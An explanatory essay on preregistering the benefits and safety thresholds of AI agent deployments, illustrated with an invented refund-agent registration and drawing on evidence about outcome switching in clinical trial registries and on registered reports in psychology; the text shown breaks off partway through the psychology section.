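# Preregistering the claimed benefits and safety margins of AI agent deployments

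## What it means to state an AI agent's benefits and safety limits in advance

Preregistration means recording a study's aims, measures and decision rules in a time-stamped document before anyone knows the results. Medical researchers preregister clinical trials on public registries, and psychologists adopted the practice after many published findings in their field failed to replicate. A newer proposal would extend it to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, with limited human direction. Anyone deploying an agent would first record what benefit it must show, what rate of harm is tolerable and what result would stop the deployment. This is meant to prevent organisations from choosing their standard of success after seeing the results.

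Deployment means using an agent for real work, either inside the company that built it or with customers. The developer is the organisation that builds the model, and the deployer is the one that puts it to a particular use. They are often different firms, and either could file a registration.

The definition of an agent is less settled. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent products, required an agent to work with little oversight, pursue complex goals (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), change things in its environment and adapt to new tasks. An agent that only processes refunds would fail the last requirement, but it can still pay out money by mistake, which is reason enough to ask what its owner expected of it.

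Little of this is public. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their catalogue. They found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products. Companies may well keep internal plans, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

### A refund agent, registered field by field

In an invented example, an online shop receives about 12,000 refund requests a month and wants an AI agent to handle half of them. The agent reads the request, looks up the order, applies the returns policy, and then pays the refund, refuses it, or passes the case to a member of staff. Before launch, the shop fills in the middle column of the table below and deposits it in a registry, a store of preregistrations kept by someone other than their authors. The right-hand column lists what the shop might be tempted to write a month later.

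| Field | Registered before launch | After a disappointing month |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tools | One exact model version and its full instructions; read access to orders; power to pay refunds up to €200 | An update arrived in week three, so only week four counts |
| Cases | All requests up to €200, split at random between agent and staff | Damaged goods were never really in scope |
| Main benefit measure | Staff minutes per request, including time spent correcting the agent | Hours until the customer's first reply |
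| Success threshold | At least 25% fewer minutes than on requests that go to staff | A noticeable reduction |
| Main harm measure | Wrongful payments: refunds that the policy did not allow | Wrongful payments that the shop failed to recover |
| Ceiling | At most 1 in 1,000 cases | No worse than a new employee |
| Safety margin | The highest rate compatible with the count, at 95% confidence, is no more than 0.8 in 1,000 | The plain count, with no allowance for luck |
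| Stopping rule | At the seventh wrongful payment the agent loses access to the payment system that day | At the seventh, a meeting |
| Length | One month, 6,000 agent cases | Two months, now that the agent has settled in |
| Who checks | The shop's outside accountants, who hold a copy of the plan | The team that bought the agent |

A success threshold is the smallest measured benefit that will count as success. A safety threshold is the level of harm, or of dangerous capability, that triggers a stated action, such as stopping. The shop has set its safety threshold at the seventh wrongful payment because seven in 6,000 already exceeds the ceiling, however well the rest of the month goes. The safety margin, which is stricter, is the gap the shop keeps between the measured risk, including its uncertainty, and the level it judges intolerable. With 6,000 cases, this margin allows only one wrongful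 payment, so an agent that makes two to six finishes its trial but does not qualify for permanent work.

The criteria are rates over many cases because an agent may pass a test in one run and fail the same test in the next with no change to the system, as Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. They advise organisations to frame acceptance criteria as distributions of outcomes and not to rely on single runs.

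Suppose the month ends with staff time down by 9% and four wrongful payments. Under the registered terms, the agent has failed on both the benefit and the safety limit. Four in 6,000 is 0.67 in 1,000, which is below the ceiling, but the highest rate compatible with four at 95% confidence is about 1.5 in 1,000. The shop could still truthfully announce that customers now get a reply in minutes, that staff time is noticeably down and that wrongful payments stayed below 1 in 1,000.

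Post-hoc rationalisation is choosing or reinterpreting the standard of success after seeing the result. It can happen without dishonesty, as a manager who decides in week five that reply time was the point all along may sincerely believe it. Outcome switching is narrower. It means reporting different measures of success from those registered, without saying so. The shop does this by putting reply times in the announcement and leaving out staff minutes. If it had reported both the 9% and the reply times, and explained why reply times now seem to matter more, that would have been a disclosed deviation, which is a departure from the registered plan reported with its reason. Readers could then have judged the reason for themselves.

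### The arithmetic of picking the best measure

Suppose the agent improves nothing at all. Any one measure may still show an improvement by luck, and a common statistical convention holds the chance of that to 5%. The chance that a measure does not mislead in this way is then 0.95, and the chance that none of *k* independent measures does is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times. So the chance that at least one of them looks like a success is

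1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*

If a company chooses its main measure after seeing the results, a useless agent can appear beneficial by chance. When the measures are independent and each has a 5% chance of showing a false benefit, the chance that at least one does is 5% with one measure, 14% with three, 23% with five and about 40% with ten.

The figure depends on its assumptions. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US drug regulator's guidance for companies running trials, gives about a 22% chance of at least one false success across ten measures, because it counts only errors in the drug's favour, at 2.5% each. The risk also grows less when measures are correlated, and a shop's are, since events such as the week after Christmas raise both staff minutes and reply times. A demanding success threshold lowers the risk too, since luck seldom produces a 25% saving. If each measure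 has a 1% chance of a false success, the chance across ten is just under 10%. But the FDA warns that choosing among time points or subgroups has the same effect as choosing among measures, so counting only week four or leaving out damaged goods can raise the risk again.

In practice, these choices add up. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that undisclosed flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data sharply raises the rate of false findings. It simulated four kinds of flexibility: choosing among outcome measures, choosing the sample size, adding control variables and reporting only some of the experimental conditions. Someone who uses all four finds an effect in pure noise about 60% of the time. Even a critical blog post, *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), repeats that figure without disputing it. *False-Positive Citations* (2018),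 by the same three psychologists, recalls that everyone had thought such habits were wrong in the way jaywalking is wrong, until the simulations showed they were closer to bank robbery. Most of the four have a counterpart in the refund table.

With AI, searching for a preferred result takes even less effort. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, the instructions, the questions and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher free to pick among them could have reported almost any effect in that range.

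### Four things the word can cover

People use "preregistration" for arrangements of very different strength. An organisation can have any one of these four features without the others: proof of the plan's date, a precise criterion, an independent comparison of plan and result, and a consequence for missing the criterion.

A proven date establishes only that the plan came before the result. *PRML*, a funding appeal for software of the same name, describes a tool that provides little more than this proof. The user writes nine fields into a file before a test, the software computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file), and an outside authority timestamps the hash. The developer claims only that this "proves the bar was locked first".

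Weaker versions are common. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a reliability study covering 30,820 agent missions, timestamped its plan in the project's own code repository and acknowledges that this is weaker than external registration. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) is closer to a real deployment. It concerns a national identity system for AI agents in China, and the operators published their measurement questions, including unfavourable ones, before the planned launch. The dated paper itself serves as the record of those questions.

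*A precise criterion* is one that two strangers would apply in the same way. Refund registrations can go wrong here even when they look exact. If the shop measures a 27% saving, with a confidence interval from 19% to 35%, has it reached "at least 25%"? The table does not settle the matter. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, closes that gap with a formula:

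LCB[μ(A\*) − μ(b)] ≥ δ_min

Here μ(A\*) is the average usefulness of what the agent produced, μ(b) is that of the baseline, LCB is the lower confidence bound on the difference, and δ_min is the smallest gain worth having, which the auditors register beforehand. The 27% result fails this rule because its interval extends down to 19%. The protocol also counts every audit started, including abandoned ones, against a fixed error budget, so that nobody can retry without it being counted.

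Published practice seems to fall far short of stating an agent's benefits and safety limits in advance. *PRML* examines 29 case studies from a Singapore testing programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and finds a recoverable decision rule in only three. Its developer is raising money for a remedy, so someone independent should check the count.

*An independent comparison* requires someone outside the project to check the result against the plan. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, an evaluator withholds the final scores until the selection rule has fixed which of the agent's results will count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, calls for auditors who have no financial stake in the company and whose pay does not depend on their findings. Psychology has a stronger safeguard, the registered report, in which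 a journal reviews and accepts a study's plan before any results exist. Secrecy can prevent an independent comparison even when the plan is good. The operators of the Chinese identity system, for example, concede that some of their figures are government data they cannot disclose.

A *consequence* is what happens if the result misses the criterion. In the refund example, the agent loses access to the payment system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls, in general terms, for criteria for retracting an agent as well as for releasing it.

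The *PRML* project has committed to going into maintenance mode if it has no outside uptake by 1 February 2027. Its page earlier gave a deadline of 1 December 2026 and only one way to pass. In August, the developer posted a correction announcing the later date and additional ways to pass. Disclosing this deviation let readers see that the test had become easier to pass, but did not prevent the change.

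### Reasons for the idea, and doubts about it

Benefits and safety limits should be stated in advance mainly so that the results can test them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends fixing an audit's questions, measures and success criteria beforehand so that its conclusions are not "post hoc rationalizations shaped by preliminary findings". Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue in *Reproducibility* that hindsight makes an explanation found after the fact feel like a prediction, and that officials who cannot tell the two apart will be too confident about what AI systems can do. Advance criteria also help deployers, because a manager who has already written down what would count as failure has an easier time acknowledging it.

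However, an agent can change after it is registered. The refund agent's model may be updated in week three whether the shop wants it or not, and Vaccaro notes that a model's behaviour can drift even under a fixed version name. A registration tied to one version may therefore describe an agent that no longer exists. The obvious answer is to register again after a material change. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly proposes that certificates lapse after such a change, but it acknowledges that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. Agents that learn from their own past work make this harder, and Huo and colleagues ask who audits a change that an agent has made to itself.

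Preregistration could also make audits too rigid. Auditors need freedom to follow what they find, and *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for both that freedom and preregistration without fully reconciling them. In a survey cited by Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, researchers who preregister reported more stress and longer projects, but on balance they recommended the practice. Added preregistration requirements may also be redundant in some cases. One assurance firm told the developer of *PRML* that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, and some laws require this.

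The choice of a maximum failure rate, such as 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 500, can be arbitrary. Huo and colleagues report that no accepted standard exists for when an agent has had enough testing, and that acceptable failure rates are judgments made project by project. Vaccaro grants a version of this objection, that any single registered design is one arbitrary point among thousands. She replies that registration at least shows which point the researcher tested, and that a researcher can register a range of designs together with a rule for combining the results. This answers the charge of cherry-picking but does not show that the chosen rate was sensible.

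The hardest problem is that a company can register a threshold it already expects to pass. A shop whose private pilot cut staff time by 40% can register a 25% cut and pass, even with a valid registration date, a precise criterion and honest accounting. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their pilot history, but admits that dishonest ones can lie about it. Some AI companies' safety policies are visibly weak as written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' policies, found that several measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the group. It also found that companies tend to promise to develop protective measures without specifying them in advance.

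Participants in an expert survey and public consultation, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. It is less clear who else would have a say in a shop's refunds. Customers might, and they would probably ask about wrongful refusals, which the shop's registration does not count.

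## Clinical trial registries, outcome switching and missing results

For about twenty years, US law and leading medical journals have required researchers to register many of their clinical trials. Medicine therefore has a long record of what happens when results depart from a public plan.

A clinical trial compares patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who receive a placebo, an older treatment or ordinary care, usually after assigning them at random. Before the first patient joins, the researchers should enter the trial in a registry. The entry gives the trial's purpose, design, locations and rules on who may take part. It also lists the outcomes, which are the things the researchers will measure, such as deaths within five years. Usually one is the primary outcome, which determines whether the treatment counts as a success, as staff minutes do in the refund example. The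 researchers also use it to work out how many patients they need. The other outcomes are secondary. The registry dates each version of the entry and keeps the old ones, so anyone can look up what the researchers had promised when the trial began.

Unlike a registered report, a registry entry involves no judgment of whether the plan is any good.

### How registration became compulsory

The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, goes back to a 1997 law that required registration for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Many researchers ignored such laws at first, and *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes the scandals that followed. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit for $2.5 million over suppressed trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Merck and Pfizer then faced criticism for withholding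 evidence that painkillers such as rofecoxib (Vioxx) raised the risk of heart disease.

Medical journals put pressure on researchers to register their trials, which the law had not done. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would no longer consider unregistered trials. This was a serious penalty because researchers need publications, and editors could impose it without going to court.

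A second law, the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, added a duty for sponsors to submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov within one year of a trial's primary completion, when researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) explains that the duty generally covers trials that test FDA-regulated products and have a connection to the United States. According to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker from the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, the duty took effect in practice for trials due to report after January 2018. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that a federal court extended it in February 2020 to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017.

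### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides striking evidence that registration changes what trials conclude. It covers the large trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) supported between 1970 and 2012. Each trial cost more than $500,000 a year and had a main outcome related to heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 2,000 tries.

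The later trials had all been registered before publication, unlike any of the earlier ones. Registration could explain the fall, since it makes it harder to choose a main outcome after seeing the results. Seven of the 30 earlier reports never specified a main outcome, while all 25 later ones did. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If those teams had been free to report that measure as their main outcome, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials would have looked successful, which is close to the rate before 2000.

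Kaplan and Irvin also examine other changes over the same period. The later drugs did not face tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Industry gave money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have led to more positive results. Leaving disappointing trials unpublished would also have made the later published results look better.

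Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. A funder with no product to sell may choose treatments whose value is more doubtful and may run the trial more strictly.

Ten of the 17 early successes in their tables concerned measurements such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery. The later trials mostly counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, which are harder for a drug to change. This difference explains only part of the fall, because among trials that counted such events, about half showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

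The other complication, which is a bigger problem for the registration explanation, is that "registered" here means registered before publication, which may be years after the trial began. Twelve of the 25 later trials were first funded before 1997, when the law that created the registry was passed. Registering late can still constrain researchers if nobody has seen the results yet, but it is a weaker commitment than registering before the first patient joins.

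Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Their sample has only 55 trials from a single funder, and the registration rate jumped from zero to 100% in the same year that divides the sample, so no analysis could separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Their result is best read as a reason to check whether registration holds researchers to the outcomes they registered.

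### COMPare

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked by hand for outcome switching in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that asks authors to report every planned outcome and to declare and explain any change.

For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol (the full study plan) dated before the trial began. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public one, so for the others the team used the last registry entry made before the start. The researcher then looked for every planned outcome in the article and its appendices. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior academic repeated it. If the article declared that an outcome had changed, the team counted that outcome as correctly reported, whatever the reason for the change.

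Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) failed this test. The trials had specified 915 outcomes in total, and the published reports omitted 386 of them. The reports also added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Authors properly declared only about 14% of the outcomes they added.

The 87% needs careful interpretation, because a trial failed if even one secondary outcome was missing. Authors reported primary outcomes more reliably. They correctly reported 74 of the 97 they had specified, but in 13 trials (19%) they left out at least one entirely.

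The team wrote a correction letter to the journal about each of the 58 trials. The letters described the discrepancies without commenting on motives, and met each journal's word limit and deadline.

| Journal | Trials | Main outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared additions per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
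| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 | 5, all online, some also in print |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 | 2, online only |
| All | 67 | 76% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

The *New England Journal* had the best record of reporting main outcomes and rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days, although it gives readers two weeks to respond. The percentages for *Annals* and the *BMJ* are based on very few trials.

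Of 58 misreported trials, one had its outcomes formally corrected, in a 149-word *BMJ* notice about a trial of computerised therapy. The *BMJ* did not correct a second trial with similar problems. *Annals* corrected a statement about the availability of one trial's protocol.

### The objections of editors and authors

Some of the editors' objections did not apply to what COMPare had done. CONSORT allows changes to planned outcomes, and COMPare passed every change that authors declared. The *Annals* editors wrote that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be wrong, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They also complained, incorrectly, that COMPare looked for exact word matches between the plan and the article.

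A better objection was that the discrepancies made no difference. *Annals* reviewed the material on one trial and found nothing that would alter its interpretation. Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT makes no exception for harmless omissions, and that tolerating small ones makes it easier to get away with serious ones. This is a reasonable defence of the rule, but it does not show that any of the 58 trials reached a wrong conclusion, which COMPare never set out to establish.

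Editors also distrusted the registries. Those at *Annals* called entries outdated, vague or erroneous and preferred to rely on protocols. COMPare had also preferred protocols, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a publicly available one dated before the trial began. One trial's article said the protocol was available on request, but when the team asked for it, the company Gilead replied that it was confidential. The editors' criticism of the registries did have some basis. For another *Annals* trial, the team found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol, so there was no single plan to compare with the results.

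The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked space to report all the planned outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues reply that articles that left out planned outcomes had room for an average of 5.4 unplanned ones. This argument is weaker against the *New England Journal*, whose 22 trials omitted 214 secondary outcomes and added only 63 without disclosure. A better reply to that journal is that COMPare also read the appendices, so a table in an appendix would have been enough.

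Several editors thought the comparison was someone else's job. *JAMA* thought discrepancies with a registry were more a matter for the people who oversee registries. The *New England Journal* pointed out that any interested reader could compare the article with the plan, and added that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. *The Lancet* left the trials' authors to respond and did not answer when the team asked for its own view.

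The *New England Journal* also disputed COMPare's facts, giving journalists a document that listed six supposed errors in its assessment of one hepatitis trial. The COMPare team concluded that all six criticisms were mistaken. In one, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. COMPare was judging its own case, but it had published its working for every outcome, so others could check it. Feedback from trial authors did reveal two coding errors among the 756 discrepancies.

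Most of the authors' replies appeared in *The Lancet*, and Goldacre and colleagues judged that most of these replies misunderstood what correct reporting requires. The *Annals* editors cited authors who had argued that a registry entry can lack detail. Goldacre's team answered that an article should then say its outcomes were inadequately prespecified, because a vague plan leaves as much room for selecting outcomes as one that isn't followed. Other authors never replied. Under four of the COMPare comments, the *Annals* editors posted a notice that the comments did not merit a response, and no *Annals* trial author engaged with the substance afterwards. The editors later explained that they had not meant to discourage replies.

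Some of the unplanned results may come from requests by journal editors and reviewers. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* (Hopewell, Witt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed authors whose trials appeared in 18 prominent journals, and 258 of 893 answered. Only 3% said that editors or reviewers had asked them to change or clarify the main outcome, but 36% had been asked for additional analyses. Most complied, often to avoid rejection. In 77% of these cases, the published article did not mention that the extra analyses were unplanned. An undeclared addition therefore does not necessarily mean that the author was looking for a better result.

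The COMPare team departed from its own plan by adding two outcomes at the end of the study, and it declared both, with reasons. In April 2016, *Annals* began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication alongside their trials, although it told journalists that it had planned this before COMPare raised concerns.

### How many switches favour a better result

COMPare covered six weeks at five famous journals. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader 2015 review of 27 studies by Jones and colleagues, in which the median share of trials with a changed main outcome was 31%. A 2023 meta-analysis of 89 articles put the share at about one third. COMPare's lower figure of 19% counts only trials that left out a main outcome entirely, whereas the broader figures also include outcomes that authors demoted, added or measured at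 a different time.

A changed outcome does not prove bias. To show bias, a reviewer needs to compare the results for the registered and new outcomes, but the registered outcome's result is usually unavailable if the article omits that outcome. In 2009, Mathieu and colleagues found changed main outcomes in 46 of 147 trials but could judge the direction of the change in only 23. In 19 of those 23, the change favoured a statistically significant result.

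The pattern is weaker in colorectal cancer. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* (Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud, 2022) found switched main outcomes in 23 of 101 trials. Of the 16 switches that could be assessed, 6 favoured statistically significant results. About 13% of all trials in the first study and 6% in the second therefore had a switch that demonstrably improved the result. Both figures are minimums because the effect of the unassessable switches is unknown.

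Analyses of larger datasets agree with Mathieu's study. Prieto and colleagues describe an analysis of 389 trials that found larger reported treatment effects in trials with a changed main outcome. Another analysis, of 13,238 trials, found an association between significant results and changes made after the trial had finished. These are associations, and a team might have had a sound reason for both the change and its timing.

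At least one study suggests the problem is smaller. It examined 600 trials included in Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on medical treatments, and found a registry record or protocol for only 123. Reviewers judged 110 of these to carry no risk of biased reporting of the main outcome, and 6 to carry a high risk. This is reassuring about trials with good records, but it leaves out the four fifths of the sample that had no plan to compare with the reported outcomes.

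Even when the reported outcome matches the registered one, a vague registration can hide a choice of definition. Prieto and colleagues report a reanalysis of one trial's data with eight definitions of "bleeding". Under one definition the odds ratio was 0.23, meaning the odds of bleeding in one group were less than a quarter of those in the other. Under another it was 0.94, or almost no difference. The p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. A team that had registered only the word "bleeding" could have reported any of these results without appearing to switch outcomes.

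Commercial sponsors may switch outcomes less often than other sponsors. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints*, examined 216 registered cancer drug trials published in 2015 that judged success by indirect signs such as tumour growth rather than by survival. Main outcomes had changed in 18% of the trials, including about 10% of those with purely commercial funding and 22% of those with non-profit funding. Companies often hire professional contractors, who may plan trials more carefully. Companies may also leave unwelcome trials unpublished, which would keep those trials out of the comparison.

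Researchers report harms less completely than benefits. Pellat and colleagues found that 13 of the 101 cancer trials they examined reported harms completely and 39 gave no information on them. Prieto and colleagues cite a comparison of 110 trials with results both on ClinicalTrials.gov and in a journal. The numbers of serious adverse events differed in 38 trials, and in 33 of those the sponsor's registry submission listed more events than the journal article, so the treatment looked safer to anyone who read only the journal.

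### Registration after the trial has begun

All these comparisons depend on the plan having been registered before the trial began, and often it was not. Pellat and colleagues found that 49 of their 101 colorectal cancer trials had been registered after they started. Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, examined 251 trials of drugs against COVID-19 and found that 140 had been registered in advance and 94 late, 37 of these by more than a month. The pandemic may excuse some of the haste, but the problem also occurs outside emergencies. Prieto and colleagues cite a set of 361 trials of exercise for chronic back pain, of which only 23% were registered in advance.

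Late registration makes outcome switching harder to detect, because a team that has already looked at its data can register the outcome that worked and then publish a paper that matches the entry. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado nevertheless found that 24% of late-registered trials switched their main outcome, compared with 14% of those registered on time. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). If it is real, a likely explanation is that teams that are careless about the date are also careless about the outcomes.

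Researchers rarely disclosed outcome changes in either group of trials. None of the 23 colorectal cancer trials with switched outcomes mentioned the switch. Kapp and colleagues found 104 COVID-19 trials whose main outcomes did not match the registry, and 16 of these disclosed the change. This matters for any scheme that relies on disclosed deviations.

### Missing results and unused fines

Outcome switching concerns published trials, but the 2007 law also requires sponsors of covered trials to post results that no journal publishes. On 30 March 2026, the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers associated with over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not passed the registry's quality control. The agency's analysis found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the requirement probably covers. The law firm note *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose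 Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, from King & Spalding, points out that the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined, so the figure cannot show whether compliance is improving.

Posted results often come late as well. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024. On average, results took longer than the one-year limit to appear, even though the makers of these approved drugs had comparatively little to hide.

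The FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, suggested that some sponsors intentionally withhold unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold accept that this may happen in a few cases, but in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. Neither side offers figures on motives, but some indirect evidence supports Wicks and Clissold. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had posted summary results in a registry, but 69% had published them in a journal article, so many researchers had evidently made their findings public but neglected the registry. This doesn't explain the 19% of trials that had still not reported results anywhere five years after completion.

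The law provides for escalating penalties. The FDA first sends a pre-notice inviting the sponsor to correct the problem. If the sponsor does not, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and a sponsor that fails to take adequate action within 30 days may face a fine. Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) puts the maximum at $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year for a single trial.

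The FDA has hardly used these powers. By April 2026 it had issued 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to Wicks and Clissold. In July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices and penalties still had eight names and showed no fines. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the FDA sent two more letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex.

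The FDA has chosen this restraint. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned it to publish its pre-notices and start imposing fines. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency set up a public dashboard of pre-notices but refused the request for fines, citing its discretion. For most of the institutions that received the March reminders, they were the FDA's first contact about this duty, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, an article by TranspariMED, another campaign group.

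Formal notices do seem to get attention when the FDA sends them. Six of the eight entries on its July list include a response letter dated within about ten months of the notice. Eight cases are too few to prove much, especially since the agency chose them, but they suggest that the threat alone has some effect.

The duty also covers few trials. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 British university trials without summary results on the registry in October 2020. It counted only four of the universities' due trials as falling under the US disclosure law, and no European or British law required summary results for the rest. The paper describes this count as probably far too low because it did not reflect the February 2020 court ruling.

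### The cost of comparing

A missing result is much easier to find than a switched outcome. The registry holds a completion date and an empty results section, so software can list overdue trials. The Bennett Institute's tracker does this with data updated weekly because, according to its page, the FDA does not publicly track compliance.

To detect a switched outcome, someone has to read both the plan and the article. COMPare spent between one and seven hours on each of its 67 trials, not counting correspondence with editors. The team had planned to continue after the first six weeks but stopped because of the workload and because journals rejected most of its letters outright. Nobody took over the work as a paid, continuing job.

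Journals could check for outcome switching with less effort than COMPare, because an editor who notices a discrepancy can ask the authors to explain it, whereas COMPare had to be almost certain before it accused anyone. Editors also have the most influence before they accept an article, when the authors still want it published. Prieto and colleagues want peer reviewers and editors to compare every article with its registered plan. Hopewell and colleagues' survey shows that reviewers already have time to request extra analyses, so they could spend at least some of that time on the comparison. *How to Get All Trials Reported* (Goldacre, 2015) makes a related argument for routine audit and individual accountability when trials never report their results.

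The refund shop's registration names its outside accountants to check the result. COMPare's experience suggests that the shop should also set aside money for the hours this takes, and that the accountants should be free to publish their findings without the shop's approval. COMPare had to submit its corrections to the same editors who had published the faulty reports.

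## Preregistration and registered reports in psychology

Psychologists took up preregistration in the 2010s, after two embarrassments. In 2011 a leading journal published experiments by Daryl Bem that appeared to show people sensing future events. Wiseman and Watt (2026) recall in *Study preregistration* that Bem's methods looked much like those of other psychologists, so other findings in the field might be just as spurious. Then in 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large team of researchers, reported its attempt to repeat 100 psychology experiments. Of the original experiments, 97 had found a statistically significant result, but only 36 of the repeats did.

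Psychologists responded with two practices, both often called preregistration. A researcher can file a plan that nobody reviews, or submit a registered report, whose plan a journal reviews before the results are known. The evidence that registered reports change what gets published is fairly good, but the evidence for filed plans is weak.

### Filing a plan and having one accepted

To preregister a study, a researcher writes down the hypotheses, measures, sample size and analysis and uploads the document to a site such as the Open Science Framework, which records the date. Usually nobody else reads the plan at this stage. The researcher then runs the study, writes the article and sends it to a journal, whose editor and reviewers decide whether to publish it after seeing the results. A null result, meaning one that does not support the hypothesis, can still lead them to reject the paper. *Registered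 Reports*, an article on the alternative format, points out that scientific culture gives researchers few incentives to report negative results.

Some journals award a badge to articles with a filed plan. *Psychological Science* was one of the first to do so. Authors filled in a form stating where the plan was and could use the form to disclose any deviations from the plan. The journal did not review the plan.

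A registered report splits peer review into two stages. The researcher submits the introduction, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Reviewers can object that the question is not worth asking, that the sample is too small, or that almost any result would count as support under the stated criterion, while the researcher can still fix these problems. The editor then either rejects the plan or accepts it in principle, which is a promise to publish the article whatever the result, provided the researcher carries out the plan properly. In 2013, *Cortex* became the first psychology journal to offer registered reports.

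Once the results are available, reviewers see the article again. They check whether the researcher followed the plan, whether the conclusions follow from the data, and whether the article labels any added analyses as unplanned. They are not allowed to reject it for a disappointing result.

A researcher who preregisters a study still needs good results to get it published, whereas journals accept a registered report based on the quality of its plan.

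### Success rates in registered reports

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports that psychology journals had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. They drew the sample by searching 633 journals for the phrase "test the hypothesis" and its variants. They looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper and found reported support for it in 146 of the 152 ordinary papers (96%) and 31 of the 71 registered reports (44%).

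When Scheel and colleagues left out direct replications, the registered reports still had a success rate of only 50% (15 of 30). Leaving them out matters because many registered reports repeat earlier experiments, often ones whose findings somebody doubts, and this could explain the low overall rate.

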